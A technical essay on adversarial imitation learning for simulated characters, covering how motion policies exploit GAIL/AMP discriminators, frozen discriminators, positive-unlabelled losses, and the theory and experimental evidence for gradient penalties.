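The simplest way for a policy to exploit the reward is to produce motion that the discriminator wrongly scores high, but this tends to correct itself as long as the discriminator keeps learning. Suppose a twitch appears in no recording, but the discriminator outputs 0.8 for it. GAIL's reward $-\log(1-D)$ is then 1.61, when it should be close to zero. PPO makes the twitch more frequent, so it soon fills the batches of policy motion on which the discriminator trains. Each training step lowers the twitch's score, and with a cross-entropy loss the correction is strongest where the discriminator is most wrong. The reward for the twitch disappears, and the policy has to find other motion that earns reward.

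The same mechanism discourages repetition. Suppose a clip is half crouching and half rolling, but the policy crouches 90 percent of the time. The ideal GAIL reward, $\log(1 + d^{\mathcal{M}}/d^{\pi})$, is 0.44 for crouching and 1.79 for rolling, so it strongly favors more rolling. This works only while the policy still rolls occasionally, because otherwise it never receives the higher reward.

The correction can easily overshoot. If the policy starts rolling 90 percent of the time, the order of the two rewards reverses and pushes it back. Exploits can recur in a similar way. Once the policy stops producing the twitch, the twitch drops out of the discriminator's training data, so training no longer keeps its score low and the policy may return to it later.

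A discriminator can lose the ability to recognize bad motion that it learned to reject earlier in training. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) tested this directly in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*. They trained GAIL on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained a separate policy on the true reward and used each saved discriminator to score data from every stage of that policy's training. The early discriminators were better at identifying bad running as policy-generated, while the final ones no longer did so and gave it a higher reward than good running. Luo and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks lose old knowledge as they train on new data. The loss does little harm during GAIL training because the policy no longer runs that way either.

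An adversarial reward reflects the difference between the recordings and one particular policy, so it goes out of date when that policy changes. A frozen discriminator therefore cannot correct the policy's later errors. If its training had stopped when the policy in the example crouched 90 percent of the time, the rewards would stay fixed at 1.79 for rolling and 0.44 for crouching, and the policy would learn only to roll. If training had stopped at perfect balance, the reward would be 0.69 for everything.

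Freezing is less of a problem for discriminators that aren't trained to tell the policy's behaviour from a recording. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that policies learned better from a pretrained, converged discriminator than from one still in training. That discriminator infers a label from the policy's behaviour, so convergence makes it more informative. Score-matching priors, which *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* describes as pretrained diffusion models, are also frozen during policy training, but they are trained without a policy.

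### *ASE* and the frozen discriminator

After training the low-level controller, *ASE* freezes the discriminator and reuses it as a style reward for new tasks. A high-level policy selects skills six times a second, and the low-level controller turns them into motion. This method needs no motion data for the new task, but it appears to encourage the high-level policy to exploit the style reward.

They acknowledge the risk, writing that prior work has observed that training against a fixed discriminator often produces unnatural behaviour that exploits the discriminator's idiosyncrasies. They cite *AMP* for this, but the citation doesn't support the claim, because *AMP* contains no such experiment or statement. *AMP* trained a discriminator from scratch alongside every policy. Its discussion says that reusing a discriminator for other tasks should be possible in principle, but that training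 on one task's motion may tie the discriminator to that task. Peng is the first author of both papers, so the observation may come from unpublished AMP experiments.

*ASE* also states that the low-level controller constrains the character enough to largely eliminate this kind of exploitation. This is plausible because the discriminator was trained throughout on motion from the same controller, and that motion covers most of what the high-level policy can produce. The main exception is rapid switching between skills.

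The experimental evidence for the claim is weaker. Peng and colleagues compared high-level policies with and without the frozen style reward, which had a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for the task reward. In their video, characters jittered and made superfluous movements without the style reward, and moved more smoothly with it. The frozen reward helped, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the controller. Isolating it would require a policy trained on the frozen discriminator without the controller. Policies also had little to gain from exploiting the discriminator at a style weight of 0.1. The controller still occasionally produced jitter and sudden jerks.

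Luo and colleagues ran something close to the missing test, but on standard simulated robots without motion capture. They froze discriminators after training and used them to train new policies from scratch under varying gravity. Policies trained with a frozen GAIL reward failed to learn. To see why, the researchers measured "reward consistency", the share of policy updates in which the learned return and the true return moved in the same direction. A reward unrelated to the true one would score around 0.5. GAIL's scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.70 across four robots, so on the worst one the learned reward was usually misleading. Keeping all past policy data in a replay buffer raised the score on three robots but lowered it on HalfCheetah, from 0.63 to 0.33.

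Their own method averages the rewards of discriminators saved throughout training, so that some of them still give bad motion a low reward. It also uses a penalty to hide information about the simulator's dynamics from the discriminator. The method's consistency was between 0.91 and 0.94. In an ablation on HalfCheetah, it could train a policy without the penalty when gravity was normal, but not when gravity was changed. This suggests that forgetting is a large part of why a frozen discriminator fails in the environment where it was trained, while changes in the environment add a separate problem.

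### Exploited rewards and overfitted discriminators as one problem

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) connects two seemingly opposite errors in learned rewards. A reward model trained on a limited set of scored examples often overestimates the reward of unfamiliar states, and the policy learns to visit those states. A GAIL discriminator tends to underestimate rewards because it is trained to treat every policy sample as bad. Once the policy becomes good, the discriminator can distinguish its samples from the demonstrations only by irrelevant details.

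Their remedy is to stop labelling policy data as negative. They treat it as an unlabelled mixture in which a share $\eta$ consists of successes. The loss on the failures is then the loss on all policy data minus the part due to successes, and the demonstrations can stand in for the successes. In the notation used for GAIL, the discriminator minimizes

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathcal{M}}}\left[-\log D\right] + \max\left(-\beta,\; \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}\left[-\log(1-D)\right] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathcal{M}}}\left[-\log(1-D)\right]\right)$$

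The difference inside the maximum estimates a loss, so it should not fall below zero, but an overconfident discriminator drives it far below. With $D$ at 0.99 on the demonstrations, 0.01 on the policy's data, and $\eta = 0.5$, the difference is $0.01 - 0.5 \times 4.6 = -2.3$. Because of the maximum, the discriminator cannot reduce its loss further by pushing the difference below $-\beta$, a small tolerance, which removes much of the incentive for overconfidence.

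Xu and Denil tested this on a two-legged walker and on a robot arm that had to lift an object or stack one cube on another. The discriminator took camera images as input, and each result is the average of five trials. On the walker, every version of GAIL came close to expert performance. On lifting, the discriminator of plain GAIL overfitted from the start and the policy learned nothing. Heavy data augmentation made GAIL work, but the policy learned faster with the new loss and came close to expert performance. On stacking, the new loss outperformed GAIL by a wide margin but did not reach expert performance.

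They also scored demonstrations held back from training to distinguish overfitting from a real difference. On the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting its training demonstrations but accepted fewer and fewer of the held-back ones. With the new loss, it accepted every demonstration in both sets. This is better evidence of overfitting than anything in Diwan and colleagues' motion imitation experiments.

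The second half of the paper deals with reward models trained on states labelled with the true reward. The resulting policies provide textbook examples of exploitation:

- The walker struck a walking pose and stopped moving, and the model kept predicting high reward.
- The lifting arm dropped the object and moved its gripper out of the camera's view.
- The stacking arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

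Xu and Denil trained a discriminator to recognize states where the reward model is reliable, and they set the reward to zero everywhere else. When they trained it in the ordinary way, with all policy data as negatives, it overfitted and the rewards were too low, whereas using no discriminator made them too high. The positive-unlabelled version had the smallest errors, and on the lifting task, its policies performed about as well as policies trained on the true reward.

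In the lifting experiments, the discriminator rejected nearly everything when $\eta$ was low and accepted nearly everything when it was high. A value of 0.5 worked best. The right value should rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil keep it fixed and find it by trial and error.

It is unclear how well the method would work in AMP. Lifting an object either succeeds or fails, whereas motion can resemble a recording to varying degrees. Retargeted clips may also contain transitions that the simulated body cannot produce, in which case none of the policy's motion truly belongs with the reference data. One encouraging result is that the new loss still outperformed ordinary GAIL when Xu and Denil gave the surrounding objects different shapes in the demonstrations and in the policy's environment, which made the two easy to tell apart.

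### How to measure exploitation

Direct evidence of exploitation requires both a motion's style reward and a measure of its quality that was not used in training. A high reward for poor motion suggests exploitation. If the reward is low and the motion is also poor, the policy has likely failed to learn, while a low reward for good motion suggests that the discriminator is overconfident.

Such pairs are rare in motion imitation. *AMP* reports pose errors but not the style rewards of the same motions, and *ASE* relies on video for its claim about the frozen discriminator. Neither compares style reward with human ratings. Diwan and colleagues found excess speed and jerk in finished AMP policies. These are real flaws, but the measurements do not show whether the discriminator scored them highly or the policy never learned to remove them.

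The style reward in a training log is also hard to interpret. Under GAIL, a perfect imitation scored by an ideal discriminator receives 0.69 per step, as does a terrible one scored by a discriminator that has learned nothing. Comparing policies fairly requires scoring all their motions with the same discriminator, preferably one that none of them trained against.

The independent measure is no easier to choose. Pose error needs a specific clip to compare with, and aligning the two motions in time can hide a motion that runs at the wrong speed. For larger collections, *ASE* matched each transition to its nearest clip, but it reports how often each clip matched and not how closely. Measuring the distance to the nearest clip would still miss a character that stands idle forever, since every frame has a close match. Reward consistency avoids these problems but requires a true reward, which motion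 capture does not supply. Human ratings could replace the true reward if someone collected them at many points in training.

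## How gradient penalties work

In the earlier example with the discriminator $\text{sigmoid}(kx)$, training kept raising $k$ because nothing in the loss limited the discriminator's steepness. A gradient penalty limits it by adding a term to the loss that depends on the slope of the discriminator's score with respect to its input, which in AMP is the motion features. Training a network uses a different gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights.

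To compute the penalty at one input, the training program differentiates the discriminator's score with respect to every feature and takes the length of the gradient, $\|\nabla D\|$. This length is how fast the score changes in its steepest direction. The program then adjusts the discriminator's weights to lower the classification loss and the penalty together. AMP's policy never receives $\nabla D$, so the penalty can help the policy only by changing its rewards.

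### Three formulas

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, introduced their penalty for Wasserstein critics, whose scores may change by at most one unit per unit of distance. No program can check such a Lipschitz constraint everywhere. Theirs draws a real sample $x$ and a generated sample $\tilde{x}$, picks a random point on the straight line between them, and measures the slope there:

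$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\|\nabla D(\hat{x})\| - 1\right)^2\right], \qquad \hat{x} = \epsilon x + (1-\epsilon)\tilde{x}, \quad \epsilon \text{ uniform on } [0,1]$$

with $\lambda = 10$. This penalty is one-centered, meaning that it is zero at a slope of 1 and grows on either side. The reason for these points and this target is a theorem about the best possible critic. Imagine moving the generated distribution onto the real one at the lowest total cost, so that each generated point has a real partner. If the best critic is differentiable, its slope is exactly 1 along the line between partners.

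The one-sided variant uses the same points but leaves slopes below 1 alone:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0, \|\nabla D(\hat{x})\| - 1\right)^2\right]$$

Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, argue for the one-sided penalty because the program pairs samples at random, while the theorem covers only partners. In one of their examples, the best critic's score rises by only one seventh of the distance between a generated point and a real point that is not its partner. The best critic may also have kinks. With a real point at 0 and generated points at −1 and 1, the best critic is $1 - |x|$, and any smooth approximation has to flatten out at the top. Gulrajani and colleagues had tried both penalties on randomly chosen network designs. The two-sided penalty gave the better image score in 100 trials and the one-sided penalty in 77, a difference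 that was not statistically significant.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, proposed a zero-centered penalty, which punishes any slope at all but measures it only at real samples. AMP adopts this form:

$$\frac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathcal{M}}}\left[\|\nabla_\phi D(\phi)\|^2\right], \qquad \phi = (\Phi(s), \Phi(s'))$$

Here $\Phi(s)$ and $\Phi(s')$ are the discriminator's features for two consecutive frames of reference motion, and $w$ is 10. Peng and colleagues cite both Gulrajani's and Mescheder's papers for penalizing gradients on the dataset, but only Mescheder's matches their formula.

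According to *A Systematic Survey of Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2020), one-centered and zero-centered penalties both stabilize image GANs regardless of the loss function.

### Why training circles the solution

Peng and colleagues say they use the penalty to prevent overshoot. If the discriminator has a nonzero gradient at the reference data, it can push a policy that has reached the data away from it again. The argument comes from Mescheder and colleagues, who developed it using a model they call the Dirac-GAN, in which the generator and discriminator each have one parameter.

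All real data sits at $x = 0$. The generator puts all its samples at one point, $\theta$, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin, $D(x) = \psi x$. With signs chosen so that a high score means "real", training with very small steps near the solution follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = c\,\psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -c\,\theta - \gamma\,\psi$$

The constant $c$ measures how strongly the loss responds to a change in a score near zero. It is 1/2 for the original GAN loss. The last term comes from a gradient penalty of weight $\gamma$. The slope of this discriminator is $\psi$ everywhere, so the penalty is the same wherever the program measures the slope.

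Suppose there is no penalty and the generator starts to the left of the data. The discriminator tilts upward to the right, and the generator moves right. The tilt keeps growing while the generator is on the left, so it is largest when the generator reaches the data. The generator runs past the data, the discriminator tilts back, and the same thing happens from the other side. The quantity $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ never changes, so the pair $(\theta, \psi)$ travels around a circle forever.

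The eigenvalues of the two equations describe this motion. Their real part gives the rate of growth or decay, and their imaginary part gives the rate of rotation:

$$\text{without a penalty: } \pm ic \qquad\qquad \text{with a penalty: } -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - c^2}$$

Without a penalty the real part is zero, so the system circles the solution without converging. If both sides update simultaneously in finite steps, the distance from the solution grows at every step. Any positive $\gamma$ makes the real part negative. The system then spirals into the solution when $\gamma$ is below $2c$ and converges without rotating when $\gamma$ is above it. For AMP's least-squares loss $c$ is 2, so the threshold is 4, well below the weight of 10.

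A one-centered penalty does not help here, because it pushes the discriminator's slope toward 1 or −1 even after the generator matches the data. Mescheder and colleagues found that Gulrajani and colleagues' method fails to converge on the Dirac-GAN, but noted that it has worked well in practice.

They also proved that, for neural networks in general, training with a zero-centered penalty on either the real or the generated samples converges if it starts close enough to a solution and the learning rates are small enough. The proof assumes, among other things, that the generator can reproduce the data exactly. AMP often violates this assumption, since a simulated body may be unable to perform a retargeted clip. The theorem also doesn't cover early training, when the policy is still far from any solution.

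### Does the argument hold for a policy that sees only rewards?

The generator in the Dirac-GAN reads the slope $\psi$ directly, whereas AMP's policy has to infer it from rewards. Suppose that a policy samples $x$ from a bell curve with mean $\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and receives the reward $\psi x$. The average policy gradient with respect to $\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\psi x \cdot \frac{x - \theta}{\sigma^2}\right] = \psi$$

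On average, the policy therefore moves the same way as the generator, plus sampling noise, and it overshoots for the same reason. The size of the push differs because, near a score of zero, AMP's reward is a quarter as sensitive to the score as its loss is. This lowers the threshold for rotation from 4 to 2. Both thresholds are only rough guides because they assume that the policy and the discriminator learn at the same speed, which AMP doesn't ensure.

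Exploration noise also damps the circling. In the Dirac-GAN with AMP's loss, the spread of the policy's samples adds $\sigma^2\psi^2$ to the discriminator's loss, the same term as a gradient penalty of weight $2\sigma^2$. Mescheder and colleagues prove a related result, that adding noise to both the real and the generated samples makes training converge.

Advantage normalization partly undoes the penalty's effect. The rewards in this example have a standard deviation of $|\psi|\sigma$, so dividing by it cancels the size of $\psi$ and leaves only its sign. The penalty still flattens the discriminator near the solution, but the policy's steps no longer shrink with the slope, so the policy may keep jittering around the reference data. A task reward weakens this cancellation because the style reward then accounts for only part of the standard deviation.

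The Dirac-GAN shows that a discriminator with a nonzero slope at the reference data can destabilize a policy trained on its rewards. It leaves out the simulator, delayed rewards and value function errors involved in training on real motion, so it cannot be used to predict how large the effect is in AMP or which penalty weight is best.

### A worked example with AMP's loss

Let the reference motion sit at $+d/2$ and the policy's motion at $-d/2$ on a single feature, so that $d$ is the difference between them. The discriminator is $D(x) = ax$. AMP's loss aims for a score of 1 on reference motion and −1 on policy motion. With the penalty it becomes

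$$\left(\frac{ad}{2} - 1\right)^2 + \left(-\frac{ad}{2} + 1\right)^2 + \frac{w}{2}a^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

$$a = \frac{2d}{d^2 + w}, \qquad \text{and the scores are} \qquad \pm\frac{d^2}{d^2 + w}$$

The table gives the scores for three values of $d$. The last two columns show results for the same loss with the penalties of Gulrajani and colleagues. Every penalty has a weight of 10 in its own formula.

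| Difference $d$ | No penalty | Zero-centered | One-centered | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±1 | ±0.98 | ±1.43 | ±1 |
| 2 | ±1 | ±0.29 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 0.2 | ±1 | ±0.004 | ±0.10 | ±0.10 |

Without a penalty, the policy's motion scores −1 however close it comes to the reference, because the slope $a = 2/d$ grows as the difference $d$ shrinks. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) shows that the same problem arises when the discriminator is not a straight line. If a discriminator's scores for two samples differ by at least $\epsilon$, its slope somewhere between them must be at least $\epsilon$ divided by their distance. The paper also notes that two finite sets of samples almost never share a point, even when they come from the same distribution. An unpenalized discriminator can therefore almost always separate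 them.

The zero-centered penalty keeps the policy from losing its entire style reward over a tiny difference from the reference motion. AMP converts a discriminator score of −1 into a style reward of 0, a score of 0 into 0.75 and a score of 1 into 1. At $d = 0.2$, the penalty raises the policy's reward from 0 to 0.748, a sensible value for motion that is almost right.

The drawback is that small artifacts barely affect the reward. At $d = 0.2$, the reference motion itself would receive a reward of 0.752, so a policy that removed the artifact completely would gain only 0.004 per step. AMP weights style and task equally, so keeping the artifact would increase the total reward if doing so raised the task reward by more than 0.004. At $d = 2$, removing the artifact completely would gain 0.29. When $d^2$ is small compared with $w$, the scores shrink with the square of the difference, so halving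 an artifact removes about three quarters of its effect on the reward.

Whether this is good or bad depends on the artifact. Suppose the feet sink two centimetres into the floor in a recording, and the policy's hand trembles by two centimetres. Ideally the discriminator would ignore the sunken feet, which the policy cannot reproduce, and give the trembling hand a lower score. If both differences last equally long and have the same size in the features, the penalty has the same effect on both. Thanh-Tung and colleagues describe this kind of trade-off in choosing the weight of their zero-centered penalty. At zero weight the discriminator is trained only to separate the samples, and as the weight goes to infinity it loses all ability to do so.

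### What a penalty on reference motion leaves free

A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so a penalty at the reference point flattens it at the policy's point too. A neural network can bend. Consider this discriminator for the same two points:

$$D(x) = 1 - 2\left(\frac{d/2 - x}{d}\right)^2$$

This discriminator scores 1 at the reference point and −1 at the policy's point, so its classification loss is zero. It is flat at the reference point, so AMP's penalty is also zero, whatever its weight. At the policy's point its slope is $4/d$, twice that of the unpenalized straight line. AMP's penalty therefore still allows an overconfident discriminator, though it makes one harder to learn to the extent that the network has trouble bending sharply between the two points.

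This freedom matters most early in training, when the policy's motion is far from the reference data. Later, much of the policy's motion is close to reference samples, and a discriminator that is flat at those samples is probably fairly flat nearby. But a short clip has few samples. For the dog's canter, the penalty constrains the slope at only about 13 points in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

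In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained small image GANs on a dataset with 1,000 distinct kinds of image. With a zero-centered penalty on real images only, training soon diverged, and the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded. For the loss they recommend, no penalty weight between 0.1 and 100 helped. Adding the same penalty on generated images stabilized training with both their loss and the ordinary GAN loss. Their explanation is that, early in training, a powerful discriminator's behaviour on real data has little effect on its behaviour on generated data.

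The result does not carry over directly to AMP. An image generator's weights are updated using the discriminator's gradient, which can explode, but AMP's policy receives only a reward between 0 and 1. A similar failure in AMP would more likely appear as a sharp drop in reward somewhere between the reference motion and the policy's, with a flat reward on the policy's side. The failure also doesn't occur in all image GANs, since Mescheder and colleagues trained a model of all 1,000 ImageNet classes with the penalty on real images alone.

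AMP could add a gradient penalty on policy motion, but this would favour a discriminator that is flat on that motion and so gives the policy nothing to learn from. The perfect discriminator in Arjovsky and Bottou's theorems is flat on both sets of samples, so both penalties are zero. Huang and colleagues' networks did not become flat in this way, which suggests that such solutions are hard to reach in practice.

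Thanh-Tung and colleagues close the loophole by applying a zero-centered penalty along the lines between real and generated samples, the same points that Gulrajani and colleagues use. To separate two samples, the score has to rise somewhere on the line, and the penalty now applies wherever it rises. A constant slope gives the smallest penalty for a given total rise, so the bent discriminator above would have a penalty a third larger than a straight line with the same scores. The zero-centered column of the table is therefore exact for this penalty at the same weight, even if the discriminator can bend, but only approximate for AMP's own penalty.

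In one test on images of handwritten digits, the researchers updated the discriminator five times for every generator update. Networks with no penalty, or with one of the other two types, had learned nothing after 10,000 iterations. With the researchers' own penalty, recognizable digits appeared after 1,000. This is encouraging for settings where the discriminator learns too fast, though the researchers were testing their own method and the task was simple.

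Penalties on the line between real and generated samples also have limitations. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) observes that they act only at the sampled points, which may all be far from the real data early in training. The point halfway between two motion transitions may also be physically impossible. Gulrajani and colleagues found that a critic trained with their penalty on only 1,000 digits still overfitted.

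### Why feature scaling changes the penalty

A slope is a change in score per unit of input, so it depends on the units. Suppose a hand is 20 centimetres from where it should be. If positions are in metres, $d$ is 0.2 and the zero-centered penalty shrinks the scores to ±0.004. If they are in centimetres, $d$ is 20 and the scores are ±0.98. The penalty has little effect in centimetres, even though the motion and the penalty weight are the same.

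In general, multiplying a feature by a factor $k$ turns $d$ into $kd$, and the scores become

$$\pm\frac{k^2 d^2}{k^2 d^2 + w} = \pm\frac{d^2}{d^2 + w/k^2}$$

This is the same as dividing the penalty weight by $k^2$.

Many programs normalize each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the slope, but the division changes each feature's effective penalty weight to $w$ times the square of its standard deviation. With $w = 10$, a hand position with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres gets a weight of 0.1 in its original units, and a joint velocity with a standard deviation of 5 radians per second gets 250. Compared with using raw features, normalization therefore makes the discriminator far more sensitive to the hand's position and less sensitive to the joint's speed. If a feature barely changes in the data used for normalization,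 dividing by its tiny standard deviation makes a harmless deviation large. If the program keeps updating these statistics as the policy changes, the penalty's effective strength also changes during training.

The choice of features matters for the same reason. For example, the character held a pose instead of rolling when its discriminator had no velocity features. In the linear example, with raw units and a weight of 10, the discriminator can reach scores of ±0.47 from a velocity difference of 3 radians per second, but only ±0.001 from the matching pose difference of 0.1 radians.

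For a linear discriminator, $d^2$ is the sum of the squared differences over all features, so a hundred features that are each off by 0.2 have the same effect as one that is off by 2. Longer input windows therefore weaken the penalty if the policy's error persists from frame to frame, because each added frame increases $d^2$ while $w$ stays the same.

Batch normalization rescales a discriminator's internal signals using statistics of the whole batch, so the score of one sample depends on the others. Gulrajani and colleagues left it out of their critic because their gradient penalty applies to each sample independently. They recommend layer normalization instead, which uses only the sample's own signals.

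A penalty weight copied from another program has the same effect only if the features, their scaling and the loss are the same. For example, the threshold for rotation in the Dirac-GAN is 4 with AMP's least-squares loss but 1 with the original GAN loss.

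## What experiments show about gradient penalties

In theory, a gradient penalty damps the oscillation between policy and discriminator and keeps the policy from losing its whole style reward over a small flaw in the motion. Experiments have mostly tested whether policies learn faster and more steadily with the penalty, and they provide little evidence about whether it keeps policies from exploiting the discriminator.

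### AMP with and without the penalty

Peng and colleagues trained characters to imitate single clips with one component of AMP switched off at a time. One version had no velocity features and another had no gradient penalty. They call the penalty the most vital component. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training, and the finished policies moved with artifacts visible in the accompanying video. The penalty also helped the characters learn many skills much faster.

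The learning curves compare AMP with motion tracking by their error against the clip, so the comparison does not depend on the discriminator's scores. The curves are decent but not very precise evidence about training stability. The table of final pose errors averages over three random seeds but covers only motion tracking and the complete system, and the number of seeds is missing from the caption of the ablation curves. When performance fluctuates, the final error also depends on when training stops.

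Peng and colleagues compared a penalty weight of 10 only with no penalty, so their results do not show whether a weight of 1 would have worked as well, or whether an unpenalized discriminator would have been stable at a lower learning rate. They also do not report the style reward of the flawed motion, so it is unclear whether the artifacts came from the policy exploiting the discriminator.

### The argument that a smooth reward is necessary

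In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis found that their method learned nothing useful unless they limited the slope of the reward, which they did with a gradient penalty. They restrict this claim to their experimental setting and to what they could compute on consumer-grade hardware.

Their method is a version of GAIL that learns off-policy, which means that the policy trains on stored transitions from its earlier versions. PPO uses each batch for one iteration and then discards it, whereas off-policy methods reuse old data and can need up to a hundred times less simulation. In exchange, they depend heavily on a value function $Q(s,a)$, which predicts the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The network for $Q$ trains on targets that contain its own predictions:

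$$Q(s_t,a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

An error in the reward enters $Q$'s prediction for one step, then spreads to its predictions for earlier steps. The reward also changes while $Q$ is learning from it. Policy updates follow the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action, so a jagged $Q$ makes their direction erratic.

Blondé and colleagues locate the source of the trouble in a discriminator that overfits to the demonstrations. It produces a reward with sharp peaks at the expert's samples and little in between. They argue that the reward should be flat around those samples, and that a smooth reward leads to a smooth $Q$. A simplified version of the argument starts with two situations a small distance apart. Suppose the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and each step of the policy and the simulator stretches the distance by at most a factor $C$. After $k$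 steps the rewards differ by at most $L C^k$ per unit of the initial distance, so the returns differ by at most

$$L\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(\gamma C)^k = \frac{L}{1-\gamma C} \qquad \text{if } \gamma C < 1$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $100L$ when $C$ is 1 and $198L$ when $C$ is 1.005. If the reward has no slope limit, $L$ is infinite and there is no bound. Blondé and colleagues call the resulting growth "compounding variations".

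The formula also shows why a smooth reward may not guarantee a smooth value function. When $C$ is above 1.0101, the sum diverges however small $L$ is. Legged motion can easily exceed this threshold, because a centimetre of foot height may determine whether a robot clears a step or trips over it. The argument is still a good reason to avoid a steep reward.

In experiments on standard simulated robots, the unconstrained discriminator gave the worst results of the options tested, and penalizing the gradient directly worked better than the other regularizers. How consistently the discriminator stayed within the slope limit also strongly predicted how well the policy imitated the expert.

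Blondé and colleagues tried to stabilize learning by normalizing returns with running statistics. This did not help, and it made performance significantly worse on two of the robots, Hopper and Walker2d. They attribute this to old rewards in the statistics, which came from earlier versions of the discriminator. They tested return normalization with a long memory, so the result is weaker evidence about PPO programs that normalize advantages within a single batch.

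They also tried giving the policy the discriminator's gradient, which it could follow directly because their discriminator takes the action as input. They added this gradient to that of $Q$ only when the two agreed in direction. The two almost never agreed, and the addition brought no improvement. A discriminator's gradient favours actions that look right at that moment, while $Q$ accounts for their consequences. AMP therefore probably loses little by not passing the discriminator's gradient to the policy.

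### Half a million agents

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* after training more than 500,000 agents. They built one configurable program that covers most adversarial imitation methods. They first trained more than 120,000 agents, drawing 57 settings at random for each. They then removed clearly poor options and trained more than 250,000 further agents with 43 settings varying. Varying the settings together matters because one setting can look useless or essential depending on the values of the others.

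In five of the ten tasks, a simulated robot had to walk or run. In the other five, a simulated five-fingered hand had to open a door, hammer a nail or turn a pen. Each task came with 11 demonstrations, from which only every twentieth state-action pair was kept. Orsini and colleagues scored each agent by its average true reward at ten points during training, so agents that learned faster scored higher. For each option they report the 95th percentile of these scores, which is roughly the score an engineer could expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

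They compared a discriminator without regularization with seven regularized versions:

| Regularizer | Result across the ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input | Best overall |
| Gradient penalty, dropout, weight decay | About level with each other, slightly below the best |
| Mixup, which trains on blends of samples | Not very sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate |
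| Positive-unlabelled loss, entropy bonus | Much better at very low discriminator learning rates |
| None | Much better at very low discriminator learning rates |

Dropout and weight decay are common in supervised learning, but Orsini and colleagues had not seen them used in adversarial imitation. The ranking of the regularizers stayed the same when they used the best settings for each one.

On the four easiest robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), regularization brought little or no improvement. With well-chosen settings, agents without any explicit regularizer learned quickly and performed excellently, averaged over 30 random seeds. Blondé and colleagues had evaluated the gradient penalty mainly on these four robots. Regularization mattered on the simulated humanoid and the hand tasks.

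### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is mostly over whether to call the gradient penalty "necessary". Blondé and colleagues showed that removing it ruins one particular configuration, while Orsini and colleagues showed that other configurations work without it. Both results can be true, but the second means the penalty is not a general requirement of adversarial imitation.

The discriminator's learning rate is the most likely explanation. Without regularization, the best rate in the large study was $10^{-6}$, at least a hundred times lower than the best rates for the agent. A discriminator that learns this slowly has less opportunity to become overconfident before the policy changes. With a gradient penalty, the learning rate mattered much less. This evidence suggests that the penalty is one of several ways to restrain the discriminator, and that its main advantage is making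 training less sensitive to other poorly chosen settings.

In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues replied that the best performers in the large study either limit the discriminator's slope explicitly or encourage a small slope as a side effect. For example, dropout at rate $r$ multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by $1-r$, and weight decay in the last layer keeps the output from changing too quickly. This is a reasonable explanation of the ranking, but it does not explain why agents with no regularizer succeed, unless slow learning also keeps the discriminator smooth. Measuring the slope of those agents' discriminators would show whether the reward must be smooth even though a penalty is unnecessary.

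The large study also supports the earlier point about feature scaling. Normalizing the inputs could help or hurt a great deal, depending on the robot, and on some robots its effect depended strongly on the choice of regularizer. A gradient penalty weight of 1 worked best overall. A target slope of 1 was slightly better in most environments, but a target of 0, as in AMP, was much better on the hammering task with human demonstrations.

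### Human demonstrations and motion capture

Most of these demonstrations came from trained policies, which are much easier to imitate than people. For the door and hammer tasks, Orsini and colleagues also had recordings of a human operator. With the human data, discriminators benefited more from regularization and worked better with fewer hidden units and lower learning rates. Orsini and colleagues infer from the greater need for regularization that a discriminator can overfit more easily to the quirks of human behaviour.

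They suggest that the human data is difficult partly because people pause to think, so the same state may be followed by an idle moment or by a decisive movement. The operator could also stop whenever the task seemed finished, while the agent always had to act for 200 steps. Matching the human distribution of states may therefore be impossible. The best reward for human data was GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$. For data from trained policies it was $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which in theory falls to minus infinity at states the expert never visits. Such a reward makes little sense if the policy cannot avoid those states.

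The mismatch between demonstrator and agent is more severe in motion capture. The human operator controlled the same simulated hand as the agent, whereas an actor has a different body from the character. If the need for regularization grows with this mismatch, AMP should need it more than the standard benchmarks do. This is an extrapolation from two tasks, and Orsini and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from them.

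The success without regularization is also harder to repeat with motion capture. Orsini and colleagues selected their settings by the true reward, which motion capture data does not include. Trying many configurations is also slow, since a single AMP policy can take days to train. A penalty that makes the learning rate less critical is therefore more useful here than in their sweep of half a million agents.

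AMP's own ablation did not test an especially slow discriminator. For single clips, Peng and colleagues set the discriminator's step size to $10^{-5}$, five times the policy's $2 \times 10^{-6}$. Step sizes from different programs are only loosely comparable, but in the setup that worked without regularization, the discriminator had the smaller step size. A slower discriminator might have closed part of the gap that Peng and colleagues attribute to the penalty.
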